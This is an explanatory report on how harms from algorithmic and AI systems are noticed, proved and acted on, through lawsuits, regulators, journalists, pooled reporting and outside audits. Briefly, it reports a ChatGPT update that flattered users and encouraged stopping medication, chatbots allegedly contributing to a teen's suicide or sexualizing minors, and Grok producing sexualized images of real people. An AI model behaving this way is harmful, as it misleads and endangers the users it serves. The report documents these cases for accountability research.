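Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his IT job in 2017. He says he then applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One email about an application arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes this as the moment Mobley realized a bot had sent it. "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire," he said later, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

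Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and the court dismissed his first complaint the following January. The law firm Proskauer (2024) explained that the court held his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

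Lin relied on the number and timing of the rejections, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some emails had come outside business hours and within an hour of the application. Together with Mobley's allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data, this made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. A plaintiff needs only plausibility at that stage. The timing is decent evidence that a machine was involved, but a fair program could also reject someone within an hour.

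The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. At the rates in the example above, 100 straight rejections would give odds of about 85 to 1. But Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, against some 27 million job offers. The plaintiffs took these figures from a Workday witness, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application had the same 7.6% chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would still be rejected every time. Real applicants differ in their chances, which makes long runs of rejections more common than that, and the people who have them are also the most likely to call a lawyer.

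Mobley needed other applicants' results, and the lawsuit gave him a way to look for them. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that four more applicants over 40 had declared that they sent hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. Judge Lin then provisionally approved a collective, which people with similar age claims can choose to join. The approval allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify those people.

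More than 15,000 people have joined the AI hiring class action against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That is a tiny part of the possible total, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period (cited by Proskauer).

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes as well. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or screened the great majority of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyze age, because the data the parties had exchanged contained no ages. If that is right, the plaintiffs have a huge set of records but not the ages that their age claim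 needs.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a problem for the plaintiffs, because a feature can't explain rejections at a company that never used it. But the comparison doesn't show that the features were harmless. People mostly join a lawsuit like this because almost everyone has rejected them, so they would report mostly rejection or silence from both groups of employers even if the features made rejection somewhat more likely.

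These are a defendant's arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the job's and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". The plaintiffs reply that software trained on an employer's existing staff can reproduce old biases even without data on anyone's race. Mobley's résumé, for instance, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

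Private plaintiffs may have to litigate such questions without much government help. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, but Seyfarth Shaw reports that the agency had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, and it has since shifted its priorities away from disparate impact.

### Arguing from the formula

Mary Louis and other rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent Solutions, which sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant. They alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who had housing vouchers, through which the government pays part of a tenant's rent. According to Chien and colleagues, the plaintiffs objected that the score relied on credit history, which tends to be worse among these applicants, and did not properly account for the voucher, which guarantees the landlord a monthly payment.

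That argument starts from what the score measures, so a renter who knows that credit history counts and the voucher doesn't can see the problem without first collecting thousands of results. Proving disparate impact in court would still take statistics. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring of voucher holders. No court ruled on whether the old scores had been discriminatory, but the action entry can be credited to the people harmed because they negotiated the change as part of the settlement.

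### After a death

Sometimes the person who saw what the system did has died and cannot report it. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after long use of the chatbots. She alleges that they contributed to his death.

When the person harmed has died, relatives often have to work out what happened from what was left on a phone or computer, as the parents who brought the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI did. A saved conversation can show them exactly what a chatbot wrote. It is much weaker evidence of how those words affected the person, who may have been struggling for other reasons, and the family has nothing to compare it with.

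The family may not have the whole conversation either. Bot Mutiny describes a separate lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl. The suit relies on her school's logs of her searches, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them.

### The Apple Card complaints

People can also make misleading comparisons. In 2019, complaints spread online that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than men. Some came from married couples who had compared their limits. New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, examined the bank's lending data and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

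The investigators first checked the individual complaints. Chien and colleagues report that in each case the bank could identify the reasons for its decision, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts or missed payments. A couple who share a house and a bank account can easily differ on several of these. The investigators then used regression analysis, which compares applicants who are similar in these respects, and concluded that the lending policy would not produce a disparate impact.

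The people who complained were still right that their limits differed and that they couldn't see why. Investigators needed the bank's records to rule out the explanation those people feared. A complaint system that never produced a false alarm would probably miss many real problems, so it is reasonable to accept a few investigations that clear the company.

A regression of this kind also takes the credit score as given. If the score itself reflects past discrimination, comparing people with equal scores will hide the effects. The renters made a similar objection to SafeRent, alleging that credit history was part of the problem. The New York investigators were applying fair lending law, and their answer may well be right under that law, but it doesn't settle whether credit scores are fair.

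### People who never find out

All these people knew that something had happened to them, but many others don't know that a system was used to judge them. As Chien and colleagues put it, people "cannot challenge discriminatory practices they do not know exist". Some people learned only in court how the formula that cut their benefits worked. The Workday plaintiffs submitted their own job applications, but the company can still argue that most of them have no evidence that its AI processed any of those applications.

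Telling people that software scored them would help, but a rejected applicant would still know only her own result. To detect disparate impact, she also needs the results of the people who got the job.

In the United States, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report data on their loans, and this data is public. When mortgage applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023, alleging racial discrimination, they could cite a regulator's study of lending disparities that used the data. People applying for a job or an apartment usually have no such source.

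Even a company may lack the records to identify the people harmed. When the insurer Allstate settled a case about racially discriminatory premiums in 2007, it held no data on its customers' race, so it had no list of affected people to notify. Investigators sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds another source of error to comparisons between racial groups.

### Pooling individual reports

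In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting people's bad experiences with a particular AI system in one place. Anyone affected could send in a report. An administrator would combine the reports over time and look for patterns, having decided in advance what kind of pattern would lead to action, such as withdrawing a model or gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The incident databases don't do this, because their entries are spread across many systems.

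Their model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run. A single report of an illness after a vaccination means little, so the agencies look for illnesses that are reported more often than usual. Early in the rollout of the COVID-19 vaccines, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later analyzed the pooled reports and found that the raised risk was confined to younger men, which no doctor could have established from a few patients.

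Collecting complaints isn't enough if nobody analyzes them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a public database of complaints about financial companies and forwards each one to the company, which has to respond. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from such trends.

Social media can reveal by accident that many people have experienced the same AI failure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The pattern became visible because many people had the same experience and could easily share examples. A fault that affects a few hundred loan applicants is unlikely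 to get similar attention.

Pooled complaints are worse at revealing disparate impact than the vaccine comparison suggests. In the earlier example, employers reject 920 of the 1,000 applicants from one group and 880 of the 1,000 from the other. If one rejected applicant in 20 sends in a report, the pool will contain 46 reports from the first group and 44 from the second, a difference too small to suggest discrimination. It would take roughly 8,000 reports to distinguish such a gap from chance. Even then, the same gap would appear if the tool were fair and the first group were about 5% more willing to complain.

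Complaints are more informative when the bad outcome is rare. Suppose a bank rejects 3% of applicants with excellent credit from one group and 2% from another. If equal numbers from each group apply and those rejected are equally willing to report, complaints will arrive in a ratio of three to two. In a roughly similar example from the paper, a nonprofit collects reports about a bank's loan algorithm and finds that it rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often. The administrator would still need to know, or assume, how many people in each group had applied and how readily they report. Dai and colleagues treat differences in reporting as a central research question.

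Most applicants for ordinary jobs are rejected anyway, so it would be better to collect reports of successful applications as well as rejections. FairFare, a similar project that gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, can estimate average pay as well as underpayment. Its statistics helped drivers organize and influenced legislation. A hiring version would have to persuade people who got the job to report it, and they have little reason to do so.

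The choice of administrator also matters. The company that runs the system can check reports against its own records and fix the fault, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore it. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up patients' notes can collect its doctors' complaints and press the supplier for changes. An outside nonprofit can go to the press or the courts, but it will know little beyond what people send it.

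## Journalists

Reporters pool complaints too, though less formally than a vaccine reporting system does. One nursing home worker's grievance against an insurer is weak evidence, but a reporter who hears it can ask doctors, lawyers and other patients' families whether they have seen the same thing. Reporters can also get leaked documents from staff and request records from public bodies. They can't force a private company to hand anything over, so they depend on finding somebody who already knows about the problem.

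In most of the cases below, victims or staff had complained about the failure before any story appeared, and reporters added documents and pressure. The Clearview AI case comes closest to a failure that journalists found themselves.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied photos of faces from the web and sold police a tool for searching them. The people in the photos had no way of knowing. In November 2019, Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, got a tip from a researcher who had requested police records and found the company in them. When Hill's article appeared on January 18, 2020, Clearview had more than three billion images, and over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the tool in the previous year. Hill had asked some officers to run her own photo through it. Clearview soon called them to ask whether they were talking to the media, so the company could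 evidently see whom the police were searching for.

The police knew about Clearview's tool but had little reason to publicize it. Johnson and colleagues note that the New York police's contract with the company escaped criticism for months because nobody had told the public about it. The notice entry is "outside researchers, 2019", and the Times followed soon after.

The article also supplied most of the proof. The alleged wrong was collecting people's photos, which Clearview didn't deny doing, so nobody had to measure an error rate. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about which countries' laws apply to the company.

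Six days after the article, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using the tool. The European fines came much later. The Dutch data protection authority reached its decision four years and four months after the article, on May 16, 2024, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and warned Dutch companies not to use its services, as Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reports.

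Regulators have had trouble collecting fines from Clearview. The Dutch authority said that Clearview had lost its right to appeal because it never objected to the decision. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable. According to Fortune (2024), the company maintained that it served only agencies outside the EU. Fortune also reports that France fined Clearview again in 2023 after it failed to pay the first €20 million fine. The Dutch fine was still unpaid in mid-2025, according to an update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024).

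In Britain, Clearview got a £7.5 million fine overturned on appeal, as Carter recounts in *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI £25.6M Over “Illegal Database”*. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data protection law did cover the company, and sent the case back.

An American lawsuit achieved more, because Clearview does business in the United States and stood to lose it. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the country.

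### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, sometimes several years' worth at once. A risk model picked out applications for the authority's staff to examine.

Parents knew that the demands were wrong, and some found a lawyer. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Dutch public bodies, criticized the authority's treatment of more than 200 families. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide attention in September 2018. They kept reporting on it for years, and members of parliament used their findings to question ministers.

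So the reporters amplified something that victims, an official and a public watchdog already knew. But a parent could see only a demand for money, and the part that nationality played was inside the tax authority's systems. In July 2020, 22 months after the first wave of stories, the Dutch data protection authority found that the risk model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. (Collecting was easier this time, since one part of the Dutch state was paying another.)

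The government had resigned over the affair in January 2021. Johnson and colleagues report that it paid €30,000 to each falsely accused family, while most organizations in their 40 cases paid nothing.

The notice entry is "people harmed", who had noticed by 2017 at the latest. The proof entry for the use of nationality is "regulator". The action entry is harder to fill in because ministers gave way gradually, under pressure from parents, parliament and the press. The model was only part of the failure. Officials were reclaiming a full year's benefit over small errors, so a fairer model would have caused the same trouble for different parents.

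### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government pays for to cover older and disabled people. Many of these plans hire NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, to manage their members' nursing home stays. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

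In 2019 NaviHealth's algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a Wisconsin plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she still couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

Casey Ross and Bob Herman told Walter's story in STAT, a health news site, on March 13, 2023. It was the first of the three articles listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They began reporting after a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. In its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, STAT credits the first article with uncovering "the very existence of the algorithm".

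It did so for the general public, but others had noticed the problem earlier. A nonprofit, the Center for Medicare Advocacy, had been reviewing such denials for more than two years. A Wisconsin lawyer told STAT that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. In 2021, NaviHealth's own staff protested in internal messages that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Walter fought her denial before any of this, so the entry for notice is "people harmed, 2019".

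None of these people could have pieced together what Ross and Herman reported that November from leaked documents. NaviHealth had set case managers a 2022 target of keeping patients' total stays within 3% of the program's predictions, and had tightened it to less than 1% for 2023. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target was to keep their total under 101 days.

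That target is harsher than it sounds. Suppose the predictions are right on average, the average predicted stay is 17 days, and actual stays differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. For 100 patients, the total then has a standard deviation of 8 × √100 = 80 days, but a 1% overrun is only 17 days. A case manager would miss the target about 42% of the time by chance alone. To be 95% sure of meeting it, she would have to discharge her patients an average of more than a day earlier than predicted.

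NaviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures and that the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. The documents are strong evidence of what managers wanted, but they don't show how accurate the predictions were. Several former employees told STAT that the algorithm was useful but objected to how the company applied it.

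Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth on November 14, 2023 (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*), eight months after STAT's first article and the same day as its third. The Goldsmith Awards credit the series with triggering at least two class actions, which is plausible for the earlier articles. They also credit it with prompting new federal rules, but according to STAT's first article, Medicare officials had already proposed rules on such denials in December 2022.

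The parties in the lawsuit, known as *Lokken*, are still exchanging evidence. In February 2025 a judge let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and what it was meant to achieve, but not its source code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open whether the program decided anyone's coverage. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than eight years after Walter's insurer stopped paying.

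### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, as they were inconsistent with its policies.

Officials responded quickly. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story. Eleven days after the story, 44 attorneys general wrote to warn Meta and other AI companies about harm to children. Four weeks after the story, the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC uses orders of this kind to gather material for a study, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

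The Wall Street Journal had reported on the problem before Reuters, that April. It found in its own tests that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors, and it reported that staff had raised concerns internally. A company can dismiss one test conversation as a freak result, but the written rule Reuters reported showed that Meta had considered such conversations and allowed them, which no parent could have proved with a screenshot. Neither the tests nor the rule shows how often children had these conversations.

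### A product that could not listen

The documents that reporters had on Cox Media Group were misleading. In 2023 Cox, an American media company, began offering small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox told them that AI would pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers and find people who were about to buy something. "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," Cox wrote on its website.

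MediaPost's *Cox Media Group Claims It Can Target Ads Based On Conversations* dates one of Cox's blog posts on the technology to November 28. In December, 404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone* brought the claims to wider notice, using Cox's marketing material and details of a sales pitch. The article called them claims but added that the old fear of phones listening in "may finally be a reality in certain situations". Cox then deleted the material from its website.

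In August 2024, 404 Media obtained Cox's slides for prospective customers and published *Here's the Pitch Deck for 'Active Listening' Ad Targeting*. Techdirt (2024) thought it unclear whether Cox could do what it advertised. The blog Pixel Envy, in *Here's the Pitch Deck for CMG's 'Active Listening' Ad Targeting*, offered the simpler explanation that Cox was lying.

The FTC agrees with the blog. Its complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, alleges that the service used no voice data. It alleges that Cox was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers at a large markup, and that only a fraction of the people on them lived near the paying business. The agency announced settlements with Cox and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, in May 2026. It made them final on August 26, 32 months after the first 404 Media story. Cox must pay $880,000 and the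 other two $25,000 each. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land, which adds that the service had largely ended by mid-2024.

The notice entry is "journalists, 2023" because they drew attention to a claim that deserved investigation. They had only Cox's sales pitch, which was false. The FTC established what Cox was actually delivering, so the proof entry is "regulator". The FTC hasn't said how it learned of the service, so press coverage may or may not have prompted the case.

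### Faster than the law

Oregon's child welfare agency spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. Johnson and colleagues recount that the agency decided to halt the pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story that was mainly about a similar tool in Pennsylvania. The story proved little about Oregon's tool, but Senator Ron Wyden contacted the agency immediately after it was published to ask about racial bias in the tool.

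In Arkansas, by contrast, people lost home care hours because of a formula, and it took them about three years and a court ruling to get rid of it. This comparison makes publicity look somewhat more effective than it is, because organizations that fear bad press tend to give in early, and the more stubborn ones end up in court. Still, an owner can switch off a system without waiting for proof of fault, which a court needs before it can order a shutdown.

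Sometimes a reporter's questions are enough to make a company act before the story runs. Rite Aid turned off its cameras after Reuters sent its findings, and Meta deleted its rules after Reuters asked about them. Google dropped Cox from its advertising partner programme when 404 Media asked for comment.

However, an agency that drops a tool within two weeks may be dropping a good one. Publicity also does little for people a tool has already harmed. Johnson and colleagues know of no closed child welfare investigations that Oregon reopened. The Arkansas case did produce a $460,000 settlement for three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

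### What reporters tend to miss

Walter made a good opening for an article because readers could picture her with her arm in a sling, unable to put on her shoes. A reporter covering a lender whose model slightly overcharges thousands of people has no such person to describe, which helps explain why slow harms are scarce in the incident databases.

Johnson and colleagues found that organizations were much more likely to respond promptly to criticism that had spread widely. When Zoom users with darker skin complained online that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for them, the company responded only after one of their posts went viral. Journalists also have more reason to cover well-known companies. Meta's leaked rules caused an uproar partly because so many children use its apps. A small chatbot company with no written rules would have had no such document to leak.

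Most of the coverage comes from rich countries. When Johnson and colleagues first gathered cases, American and European ones were so overrepresented that they had to search specifically for others. One was Takaful, a Jordanian system that uses an algorithm to decide who gets cash assistance. Officials there refused to disclose which poverty indicators it used, and it was still running when the paper came out in 2024.

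*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by journalists, academics, law firms, regulators and others, and concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. The journalists came from two newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, chosen for their prominence, so the result is good evidence that journalism can have a large effect but much weaker evidence that it usually does. ProPublica was able to test Facebook's advertising system directly, but few local papers could afford to try. Even ProPublica and The Markup generally learned of harms from tips, after the system was in use.

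## Outside researchers and auditors

ProPublica could test Facebook's advertising system without a leaked document because Facebook sells ads to almost anyone. Outside researchers use the same kind of access and can find failures that the people affected would never notice, such as not being shown a job ad.

### How an outside audit works

An auditor submits inputs that are identical except for one factor, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and compares the results. If the results keep differing over many repetitions, that factor is probably the reason. The rejected iTutorGroup applicant ran a small version of this test when she changed only her birth date.

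The auditor needs some access at each step. She has to know what the system takes in before she can choose the inputs, and she has to control everything else that reaches it so that only those inputs vary. She needs an account, and often money, to submit enough queries. She also has to see the results for each group, which the company may not report. Researchers call this a black-box audit because she doesn't need the source code.

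### Facebook's housing and job ads

In October 2016 ProPublica bought a housing ad on Facebook and excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities" from seeing it. US law forbids racial discrimination in housing ads, so this single purchase exposed the problem, though it didn't show how many real advertisers had used the option. Facebook took two and a half years and several legal fights to remove the option, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021).

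A less visible problem remained, because an advertiser picks an audience but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the ad. It runs an auction for each ad slot and scores each ad by multiplying the bid by the chance that the user will respond, then adding a value for the ad's quality. Suppose a trucking company bids $1 per click, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If every rival ad is worth 1.5 cents, the trucking ad will reach all the men and none of the women, although the company excluded nobody. Real auctions vary more, but a modest difference in predicted interest can still become a large difference in who sees a job ad.

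In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of discriminating through its delivery of housing ads as well as its targeting options. Facebook replied that the agency had "no evidence" about delivery. That April, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) published such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Within each experiment, they gave the ads the same audience, budget and running time so that only the content differed.

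Facebook reports the gender and region of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers used region to determine race. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's race and address, which let the researchers upload a list containing only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen regions, whose race remained unknown.

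The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Across the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%.

Ali and colleagues used pictures that were 98% transparent to test whether the skew came partly from Facebook learning from users' clicks. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the image. In ads aimed at all US adults, the invisible pictures meant to appeal to men reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those meant to appeal to women. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would want them.

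These results cover only the researchers' own ads, and they might reflect a difference in qualifications if more men than women are qualified to cut timber. In 2021 Korolova and two colleagues controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of jobs with the same requirements, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men and the Instacart ad to relatively more women, in line with each company's existing workforce.

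HUD investigated and charged the company, then referred the case to the Justice Department. The department sued Facebook, by then renamed Meta, on June 21, 2022, and the two sides settled at once. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, and agreed to pay $115,054, the legal maximum and about 13 times what Ali and colleagues had spent on ads. Meta also agreed to drop a tool for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers and to build a Variance Reduction System to even out the delivery of housing ads, according to the Justice Department's case summary. Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

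Journalists both noticed and proved the problem with the exclusion option in 2016. Outside researchers noticed the problem with ad delivery by 2019 at the latest. By then, a team other than Ali and colleagues had found that its ads for science careers reached more men than women. Ali and colleagues share credit with HUD for proving the delivery problem. The regulator gets credit for the action taken, since Meta built the new system to settle the department's case.

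### Auditing the remedy

The settlement measures the skew by comparing an ad's viewers with the people who could have seen it. If men should have received half the views and got 40%, the variance is 10%, because that is the share of views Meta would have to move. Meta has to keep the gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. For estimated race, the target is 81% of those ads.

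An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets these targets. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse receives summary figures from Meta, recalculates the variances and compares them with the targets. It has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can catch arithmetic mistakes but has little chance of catching false figures.

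Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system from outside. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turned the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for things like golf, a hair product and college courses, not housing, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender.

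Without the system, all 18 race tests showed a variance above 10%. With it, all 18 fell below 10%, and 15 fell below 5%. These results are encouraging for the settlement, but the test is slightly circular because the researchers couldn't see Meta's target for each audience. They estimated it from the average of the ads the system had adjusted, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. Still, a golf ad and a hair-product ad reached similar audiences once the system was on, which would be hard to explain if the system did nothing.

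On average, the system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. Guidehouse receives no information on costs, so its reports could not have revealed the higher cost. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw the ad less. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget between groups, it reached more people in every group than it did with Meta's system.

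Part of the problem is the settlement's wording, which counts views rather than people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many views it gets. Imana and colleagues calculated from data on political ads that Meta could meet the 81% target while exempting ads that account for 79% of all views. They say the reviewer isn't checking for this, but they don't claim that Meta does it.

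Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without any published targets. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60–65% Black with the system off, 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. So the voluntary version changed the audience much less, at least for this ad.

### The European complaints

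Global Witness, a campaign group, had meanwhile tested job ads in six countries outside the United States, posting real vacancies without choosing the viewers' gender. Ekklesia reported that men made up 90.9% of those who saw the ads for mechanics, and women 78.6% of those who saw the ads for preschool teachers. In an earlier British test, 96% of the people who saw the mechanic ad were men, according to Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads*.

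This design is simpler than that of Ali and colleagues, and it can't separate the effect of Facebook's predictions from the effects of price or of who was online. But a regulator doesn't always need to separate these causes. Global Witness and women's rights groups took the results to the Dutch and French equality bodies. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads, because it had failed to demonstrate the opposite. Under European equality law, once complainants have strong enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, the company, which holds the data, has to rebut it.

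France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, and recommended that Meta make sure its job ads don't discriminate (NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Meta rejected the ruling the following month (Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025)), which it could do because neither body can force a company to change its software. The American case led to a remedy without a finding of discrimination, but the European complainants got only the finding.

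A group of women truck drivers filed a discrimination charge against Meta with the EEOC, relying on Meta's own published data about job ads, according to the group's law firm, Gupta Wessler. This method is cheaper than running test ads, but it works only while Meta publishes the data.

### Grok's public images

Researchers can also measure a failure without submitting anything to the system if it publishes its output. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos that other people had posted. Grok replied publicly with the edited pictures, and some women found sexualized images of themselves under their own posts. These women noticed at once, so the notice entry is "people harmed, 2025", but they couldn't tell how many others there were.

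Two nonprofits studied samples of Grok's images. AI Forensics examined about 20,000 made in the week after Christmas and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualized, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

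The estimate for children is less certain. It amounts to 0.5% of all the images, or about 100 in the sample. Chance alone could move that count up or down by about 20, which gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000 images overall. Judging a person's age from a picture probably adds more error than that. The images also don't show whether an adult had agreed to the edit. Even so, the problem would still be large after any plausible correction.

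Officials in Britain and California began investigating before CCDH published its estimate on January 22, 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. The European Commission followed on January 26. X had already restricted Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers on January 9, and within a week it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The women's posts, the press coverage and the threat of regulation all came within days of each other, so the action entry can't be attributed to any one of them.

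The nonprofits could sample and count the pictures because Grok posted them publicly. They could not have done this if users had made the pictures in a private app.

### Checking a claim of accuracy

An audit is simplest when the company has published a number. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. Guessing would score 50% on a test split evenly between human and AI text. According to the complaint, the company had built the underlying model for academic writing and then sold it for other kinds of text. Workado settled, and the order, finalized that August, bars it from making accuracy claims it can't support with evidence.

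Evolv sold scanners that it said used AI to tell weapons from harmless objects, and hundreds of American schools bought them. A test centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tried the scanner and published a favourable report. In 2022 the BBC obtained a fuller private version, which showed that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but even 25% is alarming for a school.

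In October 2022, a student in upstate New York was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the school's Evolv scanner had failed to detect, according to the FTC. In November 2024, the agency alleged that Evolv had made unsupported claims about what its scanners could find. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Outside testers were the first on record to notice the scanners' detection problems, but schools couldn't read all of the testers' findings.

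### When the company pays

The Evolv report and the Guidehouse reviews were outside audits, but Guidehouse works only with the figures Meta gives it, and the public version of the Evolv report left out the worst results. Whether an audit is independent depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who decides what to publish.

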